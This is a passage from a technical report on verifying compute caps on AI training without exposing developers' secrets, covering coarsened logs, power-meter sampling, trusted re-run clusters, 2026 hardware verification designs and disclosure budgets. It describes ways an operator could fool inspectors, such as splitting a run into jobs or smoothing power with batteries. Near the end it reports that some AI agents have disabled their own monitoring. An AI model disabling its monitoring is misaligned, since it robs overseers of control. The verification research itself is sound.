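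Google's method of numbering values in order would not work for chip types. An inspector who knew only that type 3 was faster than type 2 could not calculate FLOP from chip-hours. The operator would have to disclose the real peak speed, which would usually identify the chip.

To hide the parallelism strategy, the operator has to combine many endpoints into one entry, such as all the chips in a building. Replacing each chip's name with a code is not enough. LLMPrism, for example, would reconstruct a training run equally well if every chip had a meaningless name.

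Daily totals are not a safe replacement for individual transfers, because an observer who knows the step time can work out the traffic per step. If Meta's chips passed their gradients around a ring, each chip would have sent its neighbour about 260 terabytes a day. Dividing that by the day's roughly 13,900 steps gives the 18.8 gigabytes sent per step. Reporting only whether traffic passed a certain level prevents this calculation.

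The operator must also coarsen related fields together, because reporting total compute as a range hides little if the job log still shows 16,384 chips running for 67 days. Reiss and colleagues found no good way to coarsen free text, and write that the effort of removing sensitive details generally makes it impossible to release freeform logs. Training logbooks would have the same problem.

### Reporting compute as a range

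Suppose the operator withholds the chip count and running time and reports only a range for a finished run's total compute. N × D, the parameters multiplied by the training tokens, is a sixth of the compute, so its range is just as wide:

| What the operator reports | Total compute (FLOP) | N × D | N, if the rival knows D is 15.6 trillion | N, if the rival assumes 40 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
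| Exact figure | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 405 billion | 398 billion |
| One significant figure | 3.5 to 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 to 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 374 to 481 billion | 382 to 433 billion |
| Power-of-ten band | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 107 billion to 1.07 trillion | 204 to 645 billion |
| Below the cap | Under 10²⁶ | Under 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Under 1.07 trillion | Under 645 billion |

Rounding to one significant figure gives almost no protection. Reporting only a power-of-ten band protects much more, but a rival who can guess the ratio of tokens to parameters can still narrow the model's size to a threefold range.

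The operator should report the band only once, after the run has finished. If the band were updated daily as compute accumulated, the Llama run would have moved from the band below 10²⁵ FLOP to the band above it on day 18, assuming all the chips ran at full pace from the start. From that date, a rival could estimate the compute per day and multiply by the run's 67 days to get a total of 3.7 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reiss and colleagues warn that rounded times have a similar weakness, because an observer can count how often a value crosses a rounding boundary to help estimate the average.

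A rival can learn much more from a report of "below the cap" when the run is close to the cap. If the cap were 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a rival might reasonably guess that Meta had used about that much, which would be only 5 per cent too high.

A verifier has to know a run's compute to within about 5 per cent to distinguish a permitted run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a forbidden one of 10.5 × 10²⁵. The operator could still publish only that the run was below the cap, but the verifier would have seen a nearly exact figure.

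### How slow can a power meter be?

The operator would want to sample power slowly enough to hide the model's layers but fast enough to show whether the chips are training. Researchers have tested layer detection and training detection separately, at very different sampling rates.

| Readings | Source | Is training visible? | Are layers visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million a second, one chip's power cable | Gargiulo and Kulp | Yes, 97% accuracy | Not tested |
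| 38,000 a second, the same recordings | Gargiulo and Kulp | Yes, 95% accuracy | Not tested |
| 47,000 a second, magnetic sensor on one card's power cable | Maia and colleagues | Not tested | Yes |
| 2 to 20 a second, simulated building meter | Kimpson and colleagues | Yes, almost always | Not tested |
| 1 a second, simulated building meter | Kimpson and colleagues | In 33% of cases | Not tested |
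| 1 a second, nine counters on each chip | Rahman and Tajdari | Yes, 98% accuracy | Not tested |

Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate 256-fold and lost only two percentage points of accuracy. A reduction of that size would do little to protect the operator, because the lowest rate they tried, 38,000 readings a second, is close to the 47,000 at which Maia and colleagues could reconstruct most of a network's layers. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed layers from radio emissions, so their work is a poor guide to how slowly a power meter would need to sample to protect the operator.

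Much less frequent readings might still be enough to detect training on one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update differ most clearly at frequencies below 200 hertz (cycles per second). After averaging the signal over 20 milliseconds, they could still detect the dip in power during the optimizer update, although they combined this with a check on faster changes.

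A meter for a whole building can be even slower. Kimpson and colleagues searched for training cycles that lasted about a second. Their software worked with two readings a second, but at one reading a second it detected only 33 per cent of training runs. Averaging had a similar effect, even when the meter took 20 readings a second. The software detected 94 per cent of runs when each reading was averaged over half a second, but 32 per cent when it was averaged over a full second. A one-second average covers both the busy and quiet parts of a one-second cycle, so it barely changes from one reading to the next.

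These limits should depend on the length of the training step. Kimpson and colleagues did not test Llama's 6.2-second steps, but for those a power reading every three seconds might be enough, if each reading averaged over no more than about three seconds. An inspector would need about half an hour of data to see as many steps as Kimpson and colleagues typically had in five minutes.

Llama's layers would be very hard to see at such rates. Each chip made about 41 passes through a layer every second, so a meter that averaged over two readings a second would combine about 20 passes into each reading. At 10 readings a second, it would combine about four. Meta divided each layer among eight chips. Without this division, a forward pass through one layer would have taken about 0.13 seconds, long enough for a fast meter on a single chip to start to show individual passes.

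About two readings a second is therefore a reasonable first guess for a sampling rate that would let a meter detect one-second training cycles without revealing the model's layers. None of these studies tested for both training cycles and layers on the same recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings, which cover 17 language models on one chip, so other researchers could reduce the sampling rate further and see whether the signs of training or of the architecture disappear first.

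Kimpson and colleagues' method detects training from a cycle in the readings. That cycle also reveals the step time, from which an observer can estimate the product of parameter count and batch size. A meter too slow to show the step time is also too slow for the method to detect training. Slow readings may still be enough to recognise a known public model, since *InferNet* identified some models from averages and maximums alone.

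Many operators already take readings less than twice a second. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that IBM's training clusters record chip measurements every five seconds. The interval is 10 seconds on Perlmutter, an American research supercomputer (*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025)), and 15 seconds in Acme, the Shanghai data centre in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*. All three intervals are too long to capture one-second cycles. IBM's interval would give four readings for each 20-second step of Meta's later runs, and Perlmutter's would give two, which might just be enough.

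An operator can hide the step time better by averaging its meter readings than by taking them less often. If a meter took a snapshot every five seconds, Llama's 6.2-second cycle would appear as a false cycle of about 26 seconds. An observer could work backwards from that to a short list of possible step times, including 6.2, 4.2 and 2.8 seconds, and use other evidence to choose among them. The same effect let Kimpson and colleagues' software detect some cycles that were too fast for the meter to show directly. Averaging the readings over 15 minutes would remove almost all trace of the cycle.

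The choice of counters matters as well as the rate. IBM also records how busy each chip's Tensor Cores are. Even a daily average could help an observer estimate utilisation, so this might be the most useful counter for an inspector checking a cap, but an operator would have good reason to withhold it.

### When the rule limits the secret itself

Coarsening works best when the rule doesn't concern the information being protected. If a facility has promised not to train models, an inspector only has to detect training and doesn't need to know any model's size. Under a compute cap, however, the inspector has to check training compute, which is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) multiplied by the number of training tokens (D), so the check reveals the product of two values the developer may want to keep secret.

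Suppose the Llama run's compute were reported as a range, from the true figure divided by some factor to the true figure multiplied by it. A factor of two would give 1.9 to 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all below a cap of 10²⁶. A factor of three would give 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the inspector could no longer tell whether Meta had complied. The largest factor that would still show compliance is 2.6, the ratio of the cap to the true compute. For a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that limit is only 1.1, so a rival would learn N × D almost exactly.

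An operator can hide details from an inspector checking a compute cap by letting the inspector overestimate, as long as the estimate stays below the cap. If Meta kept its chips' utilisation secret, an estimate based on their peak speed would be about 2.5 times too high, which would use up nearly all of the 2.6-fold margin below the cap. Meta could then round its chip count up by only about 6 per cent, to roughly 17,400. If it rounded up to 20,000, the calculated maximum would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a permitted run would look like a possible violation.

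Meta could instead have disclosed its utilisation and hidden the number of chips and the length of the run. At 400 TFLOP/s per chip, reaching the cap would take 2.9 million chip-days, and the Llama run used about 1.1 million, so Meta could have reported only "under 2.9 million chip-days". The better choice depends on which fact is more valuable to a rival. An operator with unusually efficient software might prefer to hide its utilisation.

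Negotiators could let developers keep more information secret by setting the cap well above the compute that ordinary runs use. But a higher cap would weaken the rule, and the benefit to secrecy would shrink as developers trained larger models.

### Who checks the redactions?

An operator that chooses its own redactions can use them to hide a violation. For example, it could train one model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP but record the work as four jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, all below a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. If it gives the four jobs unrelated codes, the inspector has no reason to add them together. Exchanges of gradients between the jobs would expose the connection, but the inspector cannot see these exchanges if all four jobs run in the same building and the network records identify locations only by building.

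An operator can also coarsen a power signal physically. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a large enough battery or similar store between the chips and the meter could supply extra power during each busy phase and recharge during each quiet one, so the meter would record a steady load. This would not slow training, though the equipment would cost money and waste some energy. Operators may have an innocent reason to install it, because power swings from large training runs cause problems for the electricity grid. The inspector could respond by measuring power between the store and the chips, or by monitoring the store itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

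Total energy use is harder to disguise with a battery, but it is also less informative. Kimpson and colleagues note that it gives only a weak bound on how much computation was done when an operator is trying to deceive the inspector.

Honest operators make mistakes too. Before Google released its data, Reiss and colleagues checked the records for consistency and compared them with another internal source. They found bugs in both the software that disguised the records and the monitoring system that produced them. They suspect outsiders could never have discovered some of these bugs. An inspector with only a redacted job log would be in the same position.

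Someone therefore has to compare the redacted records with the originals. If the operator had already handed over a hash of each entry, the checker could ask to see the full entries behind a random sample of chip-hours. The checker should also look for connections between jobs, because the codes could hide that several jobs were training one model even if every entry was accurate. To do this properly, the checker would need the original names, chip counts and network endpoints, which the operator was trying to protect by redacting the records.

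## Can compliance be checked without anyone reading the records?

A machine could compare redacted records with the originals so that no person has to see the originals. This could be a trusted cluster that takes in the operator's full job logs, code and checkpoints and releases only an agreed answer, such as "below the cap". A warhead information barrier works on the same principle, but a trusted cluster would have to examine a training run of about a million steps. Nobody has built a complete version of such a system for AI, and even short answers could reveal some of the operator's secrets.

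### How a trusted cluster would work

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips securely log values during training, so that an inspector could later re-run parts of the declared job and see whether they produced the logged values. Baker and colleagues develop this idea and also describe a version with separate monitoring devices, which would spare the inspector from having to trust the operator's chips. It has five steps:

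1. The two sides agree on simple, open designs for network taps and power sensors. The operator scans the devices, takes a random sample of them apart and watches the factory make them.
2. The devices record what the chips do. A tap on one server's external links could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would keep only random samples.
3. The operator declares its jobs and gives the code, data and checkpoints to a small trusted cluster. The inspector supplies and runs the cluster's computers. The operator controls the room around them and may have to line it with metal to block radio signals.
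4. The cluster picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains the model from the earlier one and sees whether it arrives at the later one.
5. An agreed result leaves the room. The operator limits how much data can leave and, because it knows which tests the cluster ran, can also check that the content is what it expected.

For a run like Llama 3 405B, the fourth step would take a lot of computing but be feasible. One copy of the model took 128 chips. A trusted cluster of that size would need about 13 minutes to repeat a training step that took Meta's 16,384 chips 6.2 seconds. If Meta had saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps, there would be about 9,300 intervals between checkpoints. If 1 per cent of the intervals were false, re-running 300 at random would catch at least one with 95 per cent probability. This would repeat about 3 per cent of the run and take 128 chips nine months,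 or 1,280 chips four weeks.

A successful re-run does not prove that the declared run took place. An operator could join segments from several runs and present them as one. Only the few intervals at the joins would be false, so a random sample would probably miss them. The operator could also submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of a data file. Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that take little compute on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights or checking that the model remembers the text it has just trained on. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and new attacks may get past them.

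The cluster also has to check that the chips did no other work. Compute accounting can do this, but the result depends on the chips' utilisation. At 41 per cent utilisation, the Llama run accounts for 26 million chip-hours. If Meta had secretly reached 50 per cent, the run would have needed only 21.3 million, leaving 4.7 million for a hidden job of about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspector could close this gap by assuming very high utilisation, but then an honest operator with slower software could not account for all its chip-hours.

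Power meter readings would not be enough to show whether an operator had complied. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), an inspector could reduce the uncertainty by re-running the declared work and measuring the energy it uses. No inspector can do this yet, and some error would remain because the inspector's chips and cooling would differ from the operator's.

### Three designs from 2026

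Both sides would find it hard to trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious function in a chip by altering the trace elements in its silicon, without changing the circuit layout. Three designs from 2026 therefore try to avoid relying on a processor that both sides must trust.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

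1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet in which the operator could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.
2. It calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can repeat the calculation and confirm that nothing else left.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic and notes which prompts and answers each hash covers.
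4. Later, the inspector picks a hash. The operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a verification facility, which re-runs the model, rebuilds the packets and calculates the hash again. If the hashes match, the cluster must have done the declared work.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

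The design is mainly for facilities that serve finished models. It would make the results of a secret training run hard to send out, but it would not directly show that the run was happening. So far the team has only simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They leave the verification facility to others.

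*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a more tolerant test, which doesn't require an exact match. All traffic from the operator's isolated computers passes through the inspector's device, which records cryptographic commitments to it, such as hashes. When the inspector picks an output, the operator has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The worse the prediction, the more room there is for a hidden message:

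unexplained bits = log₂(1 ÷ predicted probability)

If the permitted calculation gave a token a 50 per cent chance, the token has one unexplained bit; at 99 per cent, it has about 0.014. But Cankaya and colleagues calculate that even at 0.1 unexplained bits per token, 200,000 busy chips could covertly transmit 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The operator could do the recalculation inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector could do it inside one that the operator controls. A cryptographic proof could replace both arrangements. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no working system.

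The most complete design is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its taps also send hashes to the inspector, but the original data never leaves the operator's building, even in encrypted form. When the inspector challenges a hash, the operator feeds the original data into an isolated room that contains at least three small clusters. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts a third. Each cluster receives the same data, rebuilds the files, re-runs the work and checks it against the rules. An answer leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

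These clusters need fast AI chips, which may be impossible to secure fully. Cankaya proposes letting a simple trusted device control each fast chip. The device gives the chip the inputs but not the result that the operator declared. A corrupted chip can't copy a result it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation to produce a match.

For an exact re-run, the operator also has to give the clusters details of which chips and software it used, how it divided the model and how large each batch was. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that with such details, a re-run of a finished model can match the original to the last bit, so the check becomes pass or fail. The details include many of the facts the operator wants to protect, so they would have to stay in the room.

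Training would be harder to monitor than serving, because the inspector would have to treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit or tap the much faster links inside it. Engineers are still testing whether simple glass splitters can work at those speeds. Cankaya calls the design a working draft and asks readers to find its faults.

| Design | What the inspector receives | Where the original data goes | Status |
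|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of external traffic and the results of challenges | Challenged parts go to a verification facility | Software simulation |
| *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* | Commitments to encrypted traffic and the results of challenges | Into a guarded enclosure, or nowhere if the operator uses a cryptographic proof | Plan for a prototype |
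| Cankaya | Hashes, agreed verdicts and, if the operator chooses, labels for the traffic | Into an isolated room in the same building | Working draft |

A facility that has promised not to train large models might need a less intrusive test. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property called compartmentalization. It argues that serving users naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it.

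Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted room, because they let an operator prove the result of a calculation without showing the private inputs. But they are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At 40 per cent utilisation, the pass itself would take less than half a second. Standard systems of this kind hide the weights but make the number of layers public, so they would reveal part of the design. A newer method hides the architecture too, but it works only for convolutional networks and still reveals the model's approximate scale.

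### What the answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer discloses at most one bit, so 100 answers disclose at most 100 bits. Llama's weights take up about 6.5 trillion bits at two bytes per parameter, so nobody could copy them this way. The design is much more exposed. An inspector who could ask anything might start with "Does the model have more than 128 layers?" and halve the remaining range with each question:

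| Fact about the run | Possible values | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 256 | 8 |
| Layer width | 256 | 8 |
| Tokens per batch | 8 powers of two | 3 |
| Chips that share a layer | 4 | 2 |
| Pipeline stages | 32 | 5 |
| Training tokens, to within 1 per cent | about 230, from 1 to 100 trillion | 8 |
| Peak learning rate | 1,024 | 10 |
| Shares of four kinds of training data, to the nearest per cent | 176,851 | 18 |

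The total is 62 questions, which leaves 38 for other secrets. The list includes the learning rate and the data mix, which hardware records barely reveal. A trusted cluster holds the complete records, so badly chosen questions could expose more than a power meter or a traffic log would.

If the inspector only asks whether a run exceeded the cap, the answers reveal much less. Suppose the inspector asks this once about each of 100 runs and expects 1 per cent of them to be violations. The answers then reveal about 0.08 bits each on average, or eight bits in total, and none of the answers describes a model's design. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and count any new ones against a disclosure budget.

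The operator may also want to read the test program before it runs, to confirm that it checks only what was agreed. Baker and colleagues note that advance access would make the test easier to cheat. They suggest that the inspector could keep some tests secret if the program can return only pass or fail and cannot read individual weights.

The operator's declarations can also reveal information. In Cankaya's design, the operator may label stretches of traffic as, for example, answers to users or file downloads, which would show an inspector how the facility divides its time. Even unlabelled hashes reveal how much data is moving. If each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, an inspector who receives 1.3 million hashes a second can calculate that the company is serving about 200 million tokens a second. If a training cluster saved its checkpoints outside the monitored area, sending Llama's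 810 gigabytes of parameters in full-size packets would produce about 3.6 million hashes, so the count would indicate the model's size. Sending dummy data to keep the traffic constant would hide both figures but use more bandwidth.

An inspector could sometimes work out what a hash covers by hashing likely messages and looking for a match. If a hash covered only one token and the rest of the packet was predictable, 200,000 guesses would be enough. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or covering more packets with each hash.

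The time a check takes is another clue. If a 128-chip trusted cluster repeated one step of the Llama run and answered as soon as it finished, the 13-minute wait would reveal the FLOP per step, just as the step time read from a power meter would. The operator could prevent this by releasing all answers at fixed times, regardless of when the calculations finish.

An inspector could also extract a secret by programming its device to fail. For example, its cluster could give a wrong answer if the model has more than 100 layers. The three clusters would then disagree and no answer would leave the room, but the inspector would learn from the missing answer that the model has more than 100 layers. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults. The loss could be larger, because a device programmed to select which of 1,024 checks to spoil could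 convey ten bits with a single fault.

Hidden functions in taps and sensors are easier to contain, as long as the operator can see everything that leaves them. A tap might secretly store a layer width, but it would need a way to send it. Glass splitters let the operator compare each outgoing hash with one it calculates itself. The timing or colour of the light could also carry a hidden message, so in Cankaya's design the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light before it leaves. The inspector gets a copy of the new signal to check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

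### Confidential computing on the AI chips

The AI chips could check compliance themselves, using a hardware feature called confidential computing. Each side sends the chip encrypted data that only an approved program can decrypt. The chip runs the program, keeps the data hidden from whoever owns the machine, and signs the result to show which program produced it.

Companies already use this technology for finished models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in protected memory and lets outsiders check which versions the company has approved. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), researchers tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private sets of questions. The evaluators did not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind did not see the questions.

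This is good evidence that two cooperating organisations can run a test without showing each other their secrets. But the test used a finished model, and checking a training run would require protecting thousands of chips at once. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the technology is better suited to single-chip checks until protection for whole clusters is ready for regular use, although the paper relies on an older description of NVIDIA's products.

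Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a hostile state. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. The operator would have the chips on site and could attack them physically, and the manufacturer might be helping one side. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. These doubts date from 2025, so newer chips may be more secure, but the problem of who owns and makes them remains.

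On-chip checks are more precise because the chip has direct access to the code and data, while outside devices have to infer what the chip is doing. These checks may therefore suit a domestic regulator that trusts the manufacturer. Between rival states, outside devices are better because each side can build its own and replace it without replacing the AI chips.

### When a check fails

A failed check does not always mean that the operator broke the rules. Cankaya distinguishes three cases:

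- The operator can't produce the original data, or the data doesn't match its hash. The operator has failed the challenge.
- The re-run gives a different result. The declaration may be false, but a technical fault could also be responsible.
- The clusters disagree with one another. The fault may be in the checking equipment.

False alarms would be common in a large system. Cankaya expects automated software to screen millions of pieces of work a day. Even if only one in a million checks of honest work failed, the system would raise a false alarm every day or so. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. But if the inspector routinely accepted technical excuses, a cheating operator could use them to conceal real violations.

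The two sides therefore need to agree on what happens next. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses: asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, applying more intrusive checks to a narrow area, pausing the cluster, and imposing partial penalties. The clusters could first repeat the calculation, which would clear up many one-off faults without showing anyone the records.

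If the mismatch persisted, people might have to look at some of the data themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest letting human auditors see a small amount of intermediate data, and perhaps isolating volunteers so that they could not pass it on. An AI auditor could examine more, because the operator could have its memory wiped afterwards, but Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when such systems would be reliable enough. Today's AI agents are far more capable, but some have disabled their own monitoring, so neither side could yet assume that an AI auditor would behave well.

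An honest operator might have to reveal its most sensitive record, its engineers' notes, to clear itself. Meta's engineers, for example, sometimes paused the Llama run to change the configuration or dataset. If Meta had left one of these changes out of its declaration, a re-run of that interval would have failed, and the explanation would probably have been in the notes. Managed access would limit what the operator reveals, because a neutral expert could read only the relevant entry on site, and the trusted cluster could then repeat the interval with the corrected setting.

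An inspector might also try to cause failures to force someone to open the records. Using three clusters makes this harder because both sides can see which one disagreed with the other two. If the inspector's cluster was repeatedly the one that disagreed, the investigation should start there and leave the operator's records closed.
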